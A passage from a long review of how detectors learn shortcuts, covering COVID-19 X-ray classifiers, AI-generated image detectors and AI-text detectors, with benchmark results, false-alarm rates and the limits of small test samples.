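A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler networks' performance dropped as much, so the size of the network didn't explain the drop. The published figures might also have shown more obvious cases than the Spanish images did, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

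Sourget and colleagues' results show why such checks are necessary. As they expected, networks trained on X-rays with the lungs removed did little better than chance on X-rays from another collection. But networks trained on the lungs alone, which couldn't have used the edges of the image, often did almost as badly. So a detector can fail on a new collection even when it has no access to the suspected shortcut.

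A detector can even do worse than chance, depending on which collection is left out for testing. Maguolo and Nanni trained networks to separate the COVID-19 images from two of their three other collections, still with the lungs covered, and tested them on the third. When the third was a set of children's X-rays, the AUC was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they had divided the COVID-19 images. The children's images looked so unlike the other negatives that the networks tended to give them higher COVID-19 scores than real COVID-19 images. When each of the other two collections was left out instead, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.68, much lower than the networks had achieved when identifying the source of images from collections they had trained on.

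Passing the test is also inconclusive, because an incidental feature may be associated with the same class in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals as well as in familiar ones. The patient's position differed between the classes in a similar way in both data sets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both data sets, a network can do better than chance on both by recognising men. Some of the networks' remaining performance in the new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

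The equivalent for a forgery detector would be testing it on images from a second museum that also photographs genuine works in its own studio and takes the rest of its images from auction websites. A detector that had only learned to recognize the studio's lighting would pass that test too.

### Maps of the pixels behind a decision

The tests so far require the tester to already suspect a particular difference. An attribution map can suggest one by marking the parts of an image that most affected the detector's score. Researchers on Thomas Dietterich's project discovered the bubbles in their insect photographs this way. DeGrave and colleagues made such maps by gradually blending each X-ray with other images and recording how strongly the score responded to each pixel. The maps often marked the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that label the left or right side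 of the body. The style of these letters differed between the positive and negative collections.

A map only suggests what a network relies on, so the researchers tested it with a counterfactual edit, swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had such a large effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds much more than moving random patches did. These edits show that the letters and the position of the shoulders could change the network's predictions, but the published examples are single images and don't show how often this decided a diagnosis.

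They found further candidates by training a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed letters and altered the images' borders.

A map that marks the right place is weak evidence that a detector is sound. In the glaucoma experiment, the maps marked the optic disc, where a doctor would look, but the detector seems to have used the disc's size rather than its proportions. Sourget and colleagues also warn that a map explains one image at a time and may not reveal a feature spread across all the images, such as the noise of a particular scanner. Compression in photographs and fakes would be just as hard to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the same doubt in its title. A map that marks something irrelevant is still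 a good reason to investigate.

### How much thirty real items can show

None of these tests measures the miss rate. The museum's brushwork detector would pass every test for reliance on lighting and still miss most forgeries. But a detector that uses an incidental feature may catch most of the adversary's items as long as they have that feature. To measure the miss rate, a developer needs items that the adversary made, in the form the detector would receive them.

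Such items are scarce, so it matters how much a few of them can establish. Suppose the true miss rate is m and the developer tests n items drawn independently from the adversary's output. The probability that the detector misses none is

P(no misses) = (1 − m)^n

A detector that catches all 30 forgeries in a test may still miss others. With a true miss rate of 9.5 per cent, it would catch all 30 in about one test in 20, since 0.905^30 is roughly 0.05. The result therefore rules out miss rates above 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n items without a miss is 3/n. A single miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15 per cent. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would require 299 catches in a row.

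Showing that a detector does worse on forgeries than on proxies takes fewer items than showing that it does equally well. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of proxies in its held-out test. If it missed forgeries at the same rate, the chance of it missing five or more out of 30 would be less than 2 per cent. Five misses would therefore be good evidence that the held-out test had been too favourable. They wouldn't show whether the cause was lighting, brushwork or something else. To find that out, the developer would have to go back to the counterfactual edits.

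The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the 30 items. Otherwise the developer could lower it until the detector rejected all of them. The developer should therefore report the false-alarm rate at the same threshold alongside the result.

The assumption that the items are an independent sample is the hardest to meet. The 19 van Gogh forgeries, for example, came from only two men. A museum can also borrow only forgeries that somebody has already exposed. Those still hanging as originals may be better, and a limit of 9.5 per cent for the exposed ones doesn't apply to them.

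## AI-image detectors: file format, size and subject matter

Developers of AI-image detectors can make as many negative examples as they like by running an image generator. For the genuine class, they usually take photographs from collections that other researchers gathered from the web. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, and they come in many sizes. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. A generator produces pictures in one or a few fixed sizes, and developers usually save them as PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly.

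In GenImage, a large data set for training and comparing detectors, the photographs and generated images differ in file format and size. The photographs come from ImageNet, an older collection for object recognition, and most are JPEG files of around 450 by 450 pixels. The generated images are PNG files from eight generators and measure 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels on each side. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six such data sets in *Fake or JPEG?* and found the same difference in compression in all of them. The makers of one set had converted their photographs to PNG, but this doesn't restore the detail that JPEG compression removed.

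These generated images are proxy negatives, even though a real generator made them. Before a deceiver's fake photograph reaches a detector, somebody may have cropped it or taken a screenshot of it, and a platform has probably resized and compressed it. The researcher's copy has gone through none of this. GenImage also used its generators to produce images of ImageNet's object classes, whereas a deceiver may want an image of a flooded theme park or a fire at the Hollywood sign.

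### Compression as a sign of a photograph

Grommelt and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on photographs and one generator's images, using ResNet50, a standard image network. Each detector was almost perfect on held-out images from its own generator and much worse on most others. They then compressed the test images. At JPEG quality 95, a very mild setting, average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9 per cent, when guessing would score about 50. Nearly all the errors were fakes classified as photographs, and the detector trained on BigGAN's images made this error on every compressed fake.

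As in the BIAS-ID tests, these misses alone don't show whether the detectors treated compression as a sign of a photograph or whether compression had erased the generators' traces. Grommelt and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces, and on the same photographs at increasing levels of compression. The table shows the results for the detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

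| JPEG quality | Photographs accepted |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| 95 | 94.8% |
| 90 | 98.9% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 60 | 100% |

The detector clearly used compression as evidence that an image was a photograph. It must also have used other evidence, because it correctly classified four fifths of the photographs that were uncompressed and the same size as Midjourney's images.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on photographs and fakes that all had JPEG quality 96. Average accuracy rose from 53.9 to 67.2 per cent on images of quality 95, but only from 50.6 to 55.1 per cent on images of quality 60. Strong compression therefore still hurts detectors that could not learn from a difference in format, presumably because it erases the generators' traces.

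Many developers compress all their training images at random strengths. This reduces the difference between the classes but doesn't remove it, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the fakes once, and a second compression leaves its own traces.

### Size

ResNet50 shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. A typical ImageNet photograph shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel image from the generator GLIDE hardly shrinks. A detector can therefore recognise many photographs by the traces this shrinking leaves.

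To test this, Grommelt and colleagues measured how often the detectors accepted photographs of different sizes. They used the detectors retrained on equally compressed images, because the original ones accepted almost every JPEG photograph regardless of size. The BigGAN detector accepted most photographs, but a smaller share of those measuring 100 to 150 pixels on a side, which is close to the 128 pixels of BigGAN's own images. The Midjourney detector accepted a smaller share of large photographs. The detector for Stable Diffusion, whose images are about as large as most of the photographs, showed no clear trend. This is weaker evidence than the compression test, because small and large photographs may differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't resize the same photograph to see whether its score changed.

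In the final experiment they removed both differences. They trained only on photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and on fakes from generators that make 512-pixel images, with every image at JPEG quality 96 and equal numbers of photographs and fakes for each subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for ResNet50 and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for Swin-T, a newer design.

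Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, which generates images of the same size. Part of the earlier accuracy evidently came from recognising that size.

Removing the compression difference between real and generated images helped detectors generalise across GenImage. This is surprising because the difference was present for all eight generators, so a detector that relied only on compression would have scored almost perfectly on each. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models, the type behind seven of the eight generators, imitate the compression traces in their training images. The detectors may then have learned to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which would be little use on another generator.

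Equalising image size is also difficult, because the method used can change which detector performs better. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) used Synthbuster, a data set that pairs generated images with camera photographs more than 4,000 pixels wide. A photograph can be shrunk or cropped to match the dimensions of its generated partner. Pandey compared a detector trained on photographs and processed copies of them with SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. At the same target false-alarm rate, Pandey's detector caught about 4 percentage points more fakes than SimLBR when the photographs were shrunk, but about 10 points fewer when they were cropped. Both methods remove image size as a cue, but shrinking packs a whole scene into few pixels, while cropping keeps a small part of the scene at the camera's original scale.

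### Subject and style

Even when their format and size match, the generated images and photographs in GenImage have different origins. Stable Diffusion's makers trained it on LAION, a huge collection of web images, while the photographs come from ImageNet. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to separate LAION's style from ImageNet's. Asking a generator for ImageNet's subjects reduces this difference, but its picture of a dog may still differ in style from ImageNet's photographs of dogs. The researchers propose training detectors on the same photographs that the generator's makers used, which is impossible when a company keeps its training data secret.

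The choice of photographs can reverse a detector's results. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors on images from several generators. One detector from 2022, which examines noise patterns, had an AUC of 0.995 for the generator DALL·E 3 when the photographs came from the web collection COCO. When they came from RAISE, a collection of camera photographs, its AUC was 0.002, meaning that it ranked almost every photograph as more suspicious than the fakes. The subjects of the photographs and fakes matched in both tests, so subject matter is an unlikely cause. Cozzolino and colleagues suspect JPEG compression, though the two tests also used different DALL·E 3 images.

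### The same problem in 2026

Even when all the images in a data set have the same file format and size, other differences can reveal which ones are generated. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, a 2019 generator. All 2,000 files were JPEGs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The best detector, a version of AIDE, had an AUC of 0.9961.

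The header of a JPEG file contains a quantisation table, a list of numbers that sets how coarsely the compressor rounds each kind of detail. After a reviewer asked about compression, the researchers checked the first 250 files in each class. All the photographs had the same table, whose numbers added up to 1,483, and all the fakes had a different one, whose numbers added up to 375. A program could therefore separate these files perfectly without examining the pictures.

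AIDE doesn't read the header, but the photographs' coarser rounding also changes their pixels. In the BIAS-ID experiments, AIDE gave images much lower suspicion scores after compression, which would help it label the photographs here as real even if it found no traces of the generator. Singh and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the 0.9961 comes from those traces and how much from compression. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector recognises generated faces.

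The same detector had an AUC of 0.456 on a second set of 80 screenshots, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few images. It may have failed because screenshots are unlike the faces it did well on. Or it may have relied on differences in how the photographs and fakes had been processed, which were lost when both were captured as screenshots. Singh and colleagues could test the second explanation by compressing all 2,000 faces the same way and scoring them again, but they haven't done so.

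Differences in format can also distort tests of detectors that train on no fakes. One such detector, AEROBLADE, passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that reduces the image to a compact code and rebuilds it. The detector then measures how much the image has changed. Generated images tend to change less, because many generators build their images with a similar network. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), a detector of this type had an AUC of 0.740 on images from GenImage. The AUC rose to 0.762 after heavy JPEG compression of all the images, as if compression made fakes easier to find.

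Zhou and Wang attribute this mainly to file format. GenImage's photographs were already JPEGs, so compressing them again changed them less than it changed the PNG fakes. When the researchers saved all images as JPEGs of quality 95 before applying the heavy compression, the rise in AUC fell from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN's small images, for which the AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979. Saving the images as JPEGs first changed the AUC on images without heavy compression by no more than 0.01.

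The effect was small and appeared in only one of four versions of the detector. The other three got worse under compression from the start. But it shows that a difference in format can reverse a finding about robustness while barely changing the main score. The correction may also be incomplete, because the photographs had still been compressed one more time than the fakes.

### Images that circulated as real

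Researchers have tried to make tests more realistic by collecting images from social media. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), the WildRF dataset takes its fakes from posts tagged #midjourney or #aigenerated and its photographs from posts tagged #nofilter or #streetphotography. These images have gone through a platform's compression, but people who label their work as AI-generated aren't deceiving anyone and may choose showier subjects than a deceiver would.

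Another widely used collection, Chameleon, has a much cruder flaw. Pandey found that all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with 1 of its 11,170 generated images, so width alone separates the two groups almost perfectly. The detectors Pandey tested hardly used this cue, however, because they resize or crop every image first. Pandey gave the generated images the dimensions of real ones, and made a control version with the same amount of resizing and compression but the original proportions. Comparing the two versions showed that removing the size cue lowered the detectors' performance by at most about 4 percentage points, while the extra round of processing reduced it by 5 to 11.

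Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected images for *WildAIGC-Bench* by following news events and false claims instead of AI hashtags. The benchmark has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, mostly from fact-checks and news reports, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for each AI image, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. The team tested 24 detectors: ten ordinary image classifiers, six language models adapted to examine images for signs of forgery, and eight general-purpose AI models given a short instruction.

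The table gives results for some of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column is an average over eight older benchmarks. The team didn't test the general-purpose models on those.

| Detector | AI images missed | Photographs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on older benchmarks |
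|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 63.7% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 86.9% |
| DDA | 62.3% | 8.5% | 64.6% | 85.1% |
| OmniAID | 69.2% | 5.8% | 62.5% | 91.0% |
| PE-518 | 77.2% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 95.0% |
| AIDE | 78.7% | 12.4% | 54.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% | not tested |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 40.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | not tested |

On average, the ten image classifiers missed 72 per cent of the AI images. At least 18 of the 24 detectors missed the same 222 images, or 37 per cent of the collection. B-Free and DDA, both trained on fakes derived from real photographs, had the highest balanced accuracy among the image classifiers.

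PE-518 is the clearest example of a good held-out score that doesn't carry over to a new benchmark. Yu and colleagues trained it partly on WildRF, and its balanced accuracy on WildRF's test images was 99.4 per cent. Its average AUC was 0.986 on the older benchmarks but 0.566 on the new one, so changing the threshold could not make it a good detector of the new benchmark's images.

Many of the missed images are photographs with only a small part changed. In one case, a business submitted a picture of its storefront to prove it had cleared a fire hazard, but an AI tool had removed two parked vehicles from the picture. No detector both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of the team's 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures.

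The general-purpose models did better partly because they used information outside the picture. For 126 images, the team tested both the file as found, often a screenshot of a post, and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered these models' detection rate by 13 percentage points on average. The drop was 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's logo, and text about the claim. A logo is good evidence, but someone trying to deceive people can also crop it out. Some of these images, and the articles debunking them, may also have been in the models' training data.

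Cropping helped most of the image classifiers. AIDE's detection rate on these 126 images, for example, rose from 12 to 35 per cent. According to Singh and colleagues, AIDE examines the two plainest and two busiest small patches of an image. In a screenshot, those patches may well come from the blank background and the text.

The benchmark is much closer to a deceiver's output than earlier ones, but it contains only fakes that somebody exposed. Some of its AI images are openly labelled advertisements, and others are real recordings sharpened with AI, which a detector's maker might not want to count as fakes. Its photographs come from far fewer websites than its AI images, and two news sites supplied 378 of the 638 photographs. The false-alarm rates therefore apply mainly to professional news photographs, and could be higher for phone pictures forwarded several times.

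### Why a detector misses a shared image

A detector may miss a shared fake because it relied on an incidental feature that the fake lacks, because it wasn't trained on the generator's images, or because processing destroyed the traces it needed. The new benchmark combines all three causes, so its scores don't separate their effects. More controlled experiments can isolate each cause.

Better training examples stop detectors from relying on incidental features, as they did in part for the GenImage detectors. The Chameleon results suggest that such features aren't always the main problem, since those detectors' performance fell more from processing than from losing the size cue.

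Detectors can still fail on new generators even if the two training classes match perfectly, because a generator's traces can be extremely specific. Pandey tested a method similar to AEROBLADE on 200 images from the generator SDXL, whose makers have published two slightly different versions of its autoencoder. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the method caught all 200 images with one version, and 7 or 31 per cent with the other, depending on how Pandey matched the photographs' size. Pandey identified the right version only after the first one had failed. A small software update can evidently make a detector of this kind miss most of a generator's images.

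Pandey took fakes from three generators, shrank them by a quarter and compressed them. The photographs went through the same steps so that neither class had a distinctive format, and Pandey then reset the threshold. A detector that used the autoencoder's traces caught 97 per cent of the fakes before processing and 78 per cent after it. SimLBR, which relies more on what an image depicts, caught between 87 and 92 per cent under every kind of processing in the experiment. Processing therefore destroys some of the evidence that detectors use, but not all of it. *TrueFake* (2025), which introduces a data set of images shared on social networks, reports earlier findings that sharing hardly affects visible quality but greatly weakens forensic traces. It adds that platforms often change their processing, so a detector adapted to one version may not suit the next.

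When a detector misses a fake, a developer who has the generator's original file can often find the cause. If the detector also misses the original, the likely cause is an unfamiliar generator. If it catches the original but misses the shared copy, processing caused the miss. Scoring some photographs before and after the same processing, as in BIAS-ID, can show whether the detector treats the processing as a sign of authenticity. This approach works less well for edited photographs, because most of the picture never had any traces of a generator.

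### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a picture editor thinks an image is equally likely to be AI-made or genuine, and B-Free's error rates from the new benchmark apply. A rejection by B-Free raises the probability that the image is AI-made from 50 to 92 per cent, while an acceptance lowers it only to 40 per cent. For Gemini, the most accurate detector in the study, the probability is 97 per cent after a rejection and 29 per cent after an acceptance. A rejection is therefore strong evidence that an image is AI-made, but an acceptance is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

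Even a rejection is weaker evidence when the picture has been heavily processed. At thresholds meant to reject 5 per cent of photographs, Pandey's detectors rejected 15 to 19 per cent after moderate JPEG compression. If B-Free's false-alarm rate rose to 15 per cent and its miss rate stayed the same, a rejection would raise the probability that a picture is AI-generated to only 71 per cent.

Combining detectors doesn't solve this. Yu and colleagues paired image classifiers with general-purpose models and rejected an image if either one flagged it as AI-generated. The typical pair caught 9 percentage points more of the AI images than the general-purpose model alone, but it also rejected 9 points more of the photographs.

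A watermark or a signed record of a file's origin doesn't depend on a detector's training examples, but it is often missing. In 2026, OpenAI began adding an invisible watermark called SynthID to its images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports checking for it in 200 GPT-Image-2 images shared on X and 200 real photographs. The check found the watermark in 36 of the GPT-Image-2 images and none of the photographs. Many of the GPT-Image-2 images probably date from before OpenAI had introduced the watermark everywhere. Finding it is strong evidence that an image is AI-made, but during the rollout its absence was very little evidence that an image was real.

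Signed records have a similar gap, because a platform or a screenshot can remove them. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) also points out that a valid record shows how a file was made, not whether the pictured event happened. A genuine photograph with a false date would pass every test in this section.

The picture editor should therefore look for the earliest copy of the image, which has probably lost the fewest traces, and ask the detector's maker for error rates on images that arrived by a similar route. An original photograph, or another picture of the same event, can settle cases where the detectors failed, such as the storefront.

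## AI-text detectors: typical wording and unrepresentative writers

To train an AI-text detector, developers usually take human writing from an existing collection and have one or a few language models write on the same subjects. HC3, for example, has human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. For *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) removed duplicate questions from HC3, leaving 23,363, of which 69 per cent came from one Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For a second dataset, they took 15,000 questions with human answers from the same forum and had one model, Mistral-7B, answer each question once.

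Such sets differ from real use in two ways. Somebody who passes off AI text as their own may prompt the model at length, edit its output and mix it with their own sentences, so a detector trained on unedited answers to simple prompts may miss the result. The people whose writing is checked may also write differently from the Reddit users who supplied the human examples, in which case the detector can mislabel honest writers' work as AI text.

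Language models tend to give longer answers than people do, so a detector could score well by measuring length. Baidya and colleagues removed this cue by matching each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20 per cent. The detectors they fine-tuned still had AUCs of at least 0.994 on held-out answers, so length was evidently not the only difference the detectors could use. All of them did worse on the other set. Matching lengths doesn't remove formatting cues, such as the line breaks and double spaces in the scientific abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined.

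### Formal essays and predictable wording

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) measured how often eight detectors flagged careful human prose. At thresholds where each detector flagged 5 per cent of informal human writing, the four strongest flagged between 71 and 98 per cent of formal essays by native English speakers, while the other four flagged between 2 and 12 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. One of the strongest detectors, built on a network called ELECTRA, flagged 40 per cent of the essays at a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 5.5 per cent at a threshold chosen to catch 90 per cent of AI text from familiar sources.

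Developers build these detectors by taking a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on labelled examples. Smirnov argues that the original network already places texts on a scale from unusual to predictable wording, which Smirnov calls typicality, and that fine-tuning mainly stretches this scale. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their output falls at the predictable end, but polished human prose does too.

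Smirnov found the scale by running AI texts and human answers from HC3 through networks that had not been fine-tuned. A network represents each text as a long list of numbers, and the scale runs from the average list for the human answers to the average for the AI texts. A simple classifier using one of these networks had an AUC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.831 for a fully fine-tuned detector. Its improvement over the 0.5 expected by chance was 76 per cent of the fine-tuned detector's improvement.

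Smirnov then split what the fine-tuned detector uses into the part along the scale and the rest. On unfamiliar generators, the part along the scale had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the rest. When the human and AI texts in a test were equally typical, the detector's AUC on these generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

Changes in wording also had the predicted effect. Raising a model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often, let 86 of 100 previously caught texts pass as human. Correcting the grammar of non-native writers' essays raised the essays' AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as it did for fluent native writing.

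This evidence supports "amplifying" better than "not learning". On text from familiar sources, the detector's AUC stayed at 0.99 even when typicality was equal, so fine-tuning had taught it something besides typicality. The unmodified scale also couldn't separate the output of commercial models from 2025 from *New York Times* articles, with AUCs of 0.5 or less, and fine-tuned detectors did better in all 27 comparisons. Smirnov accepts that typicality is the dominant cue but not the only one. A simple classifier given about 25 labelled examples per class had an AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector, but those examples apparently came from the same material as the test, which makes the result weaker than it looks.

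It is also uncertain whether the scale measures predictability. When Smirnov equalised predictability as measured by a separate language model, the AUC on unfamiliar generators hardly changed (0.83). The evidence for the scale therefore comes mainly from the internals of the networks it is supposed to explain.

A competing explanation is the makeup of the training set. If most human examples are casual forum answers and the machine examples are tidy prose, the detector can learn to separate them by formality, an incidental difference. A classifier that counted only short strings of characters, with no measure of predictability, flagged 90 per cent of the *New York Times* articles at its own threshold, which supports this explanation. But when Smirnov varied temperature and formality separately in 102 texts, typicality had 2.6 to 8.6 times the effect of formality. Typicality and the makeup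 of the training set probably both contribute.

Smirnov concludes that a detector cannot catch unfamiliar generators without raising false alarms on formal writing. To catch 90 per cent of text from such generators, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69 per cent of formal human writing from other collections. None of six kinds of correction fixed this problem without weakening detection or moving the false alarms to another group. Adding formal human writing to the training data did help, lowering the detector's false-alarm rate on the essays from 68 to 42 per cent at the same detection rate. The conclusion therefore applies best to detectors whose makers have no such writing to train on.

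### Recognising the corpus

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested whether detectors identify machine authorship or particular collections of text. They trained simple classifiers separately on two competition data sets, using 30 measurable features of a text, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its sentence lengths. The human texts in PAN CLEF come largely from fiction, while those in COLING include Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 score of 0.97 on held-out PAN CLEF texts and 0.67 on COLING.

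To find the cause, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The PAN CLEF classifier relied most on the variety of parts of speech, and the COLING classifier on the number of paragraphs and how much the text could be compressed. They conclude that each classifier had learned what AI text looks like in one collection.

Paragraph count is the clearest example. Human texts that the COLING classifier accepted had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the AI texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged each had a median of one. In a sample of 10,000 texts, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, or 74 per cent. Its F1 score was still 0.81, because the score was calculated for the AI class only. Flagging every text in the sample would have scored 0.77.

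These results show a strong association between paragraphs and verdicts, but Pudasaini and colleagues didn't test whether adding or removing paragraph breaks changed the verdicts. One of their results also counts against pure corpus recognition. On a third collection, a combination of four PAN CLEF classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for the best single classifier. That gain is surprisingly large for a combination of similar classifiers, but if it holds up, the classifiers had learned something that applies outside their own corpus.

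The training corpus can also affect how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) trained the network RoBERTa on an extended version of HC3, and it flagged 520 of 1,199 human news articles, or 43 per cent. When they trained it on a more varied collection, it flagged one. But a smaller network trained on the extended HC3 also flagged only one, so the corpus doesn't fully explain the difference. They trained each detector only once, so the results may partly reflect chance.

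The RoBERTa detector with the varied training set flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions, a false-alarm rate of 16.95 per cent. Morloher and colleagues suspect that the even, predictable style of encyclopedias is the cause, but they didn't measure predictability. The detector also caught a larger share of AI-written Wikipedia introductions (87 per cent) than of AI-written news articles (48 per cent). Different models wrote the two sets of AI texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the detector gives encyclopedic prose higher scores whether a person or an AI wrote it.

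### Non-native writers

The best-known accusation that detectors are unfair dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays for TOEFL, an English-language test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that the detectors flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and almost none of the American ones. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary.

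Smirnov's grammar corrections had the opposite effect on non-native essays, but predictability could explain both results, because rarer words make a text less predictable and correct grammar makes it more predictable.

The two groups of essays in the 2023 study differed in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that higher scores for non-native writing may reflect the subject, the conventions of a discipline or a writer's habits. It therefore compares original and edited versions of the same text.

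Later tests have had mixed results. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. They found no higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native writers were less predictable on average than those by native writers. A detector that flags predictable text should therefore flag non-native writers of Czech less often than native ones.

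But some detectors still have this problem. When set to catch 90 per cent of text from unfamiliar generators, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 46 per cent of essays by non-native writers, even after a correction for fairness. Detectors built on two other networks flagged 13 per cent or less. The 2023 finding is therefore a good reason to test each detector on non-native writing, but it doesn't establish that today's detectors are biased. Autistic writers may face a similar risk, although *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* calls the earlier evidence anecdotal.

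### Commercial detectors

Leading commercial detectors do much better on human writing than the public ones above. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage with similar content and length, which makes this a harder test than comparing unrelated texts. Pangram's AUC was at least 0.997 for every model and type of text, and GPTZero's was at least 0.96. A public RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.78. Its training on an outdated adversary may explain part of the difference.

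Pangram was the only detector in the study that could keep its false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. The Decoder reports that GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of longer human texts but performed poorly on very short ones. BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that the public detector flagged up to 78 per cent of human text.

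Two newer evaluations included text that is closer to what a dishonest writer might submit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took 495 passages by 99 authors from before 2022 and had three 2026 models write new pieces, either from a short prompt or in imitation of an author's style. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts of published articles or write new ones from the articles. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that disguises machine text. The table gives their results for articles from 2013 to 2015, whose original abstracts were certainly written by humans.

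| Text | Tested by | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| AI passages from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| AI passages imitating an author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| Human abstracts | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| AI abstracts written from the article | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 84% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by AI | Karr and colleagues | 64% | 38% |
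| All AI versions after the humaniser | Karr and colleagues | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Both detectors did well on human text and on plainly prompted AI text. Originality.ai, which only Epoch AI included, flagged 4 per cent of the human passages. Imitation was most effective in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25 per cent of the passages overall and 48 per cent of those by Gemini. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study in which detectors did poorly on AI sentences that humans had edited and on documents that often switched between human and AI authorship.

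The humaniser defeated both detectors almost completely. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood another humaniser, StealthGPT, so a detector's success against one humaniser is little evidence of how it will do against another. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanised abstracts kept their meaning, so a writer might have to repair them before use.

Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on original abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15 per cent and GPTZero 9 per cent, with much higher rates in theology than in chemistry. Karr and colleagues attribute this difference partly to uneven error between disciplines. Greater use of AI by recent authors is a more likely explanation, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, though academic style may also have changed.

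The admissions essays are probably the best evidence about false alarms in actual use. Isley and colleagues report that GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three application cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. The company is unlikely to have trained on those essays, because they were private, but it may have trained on the public texts in the other tests. By 2025, 56 per cent of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence.

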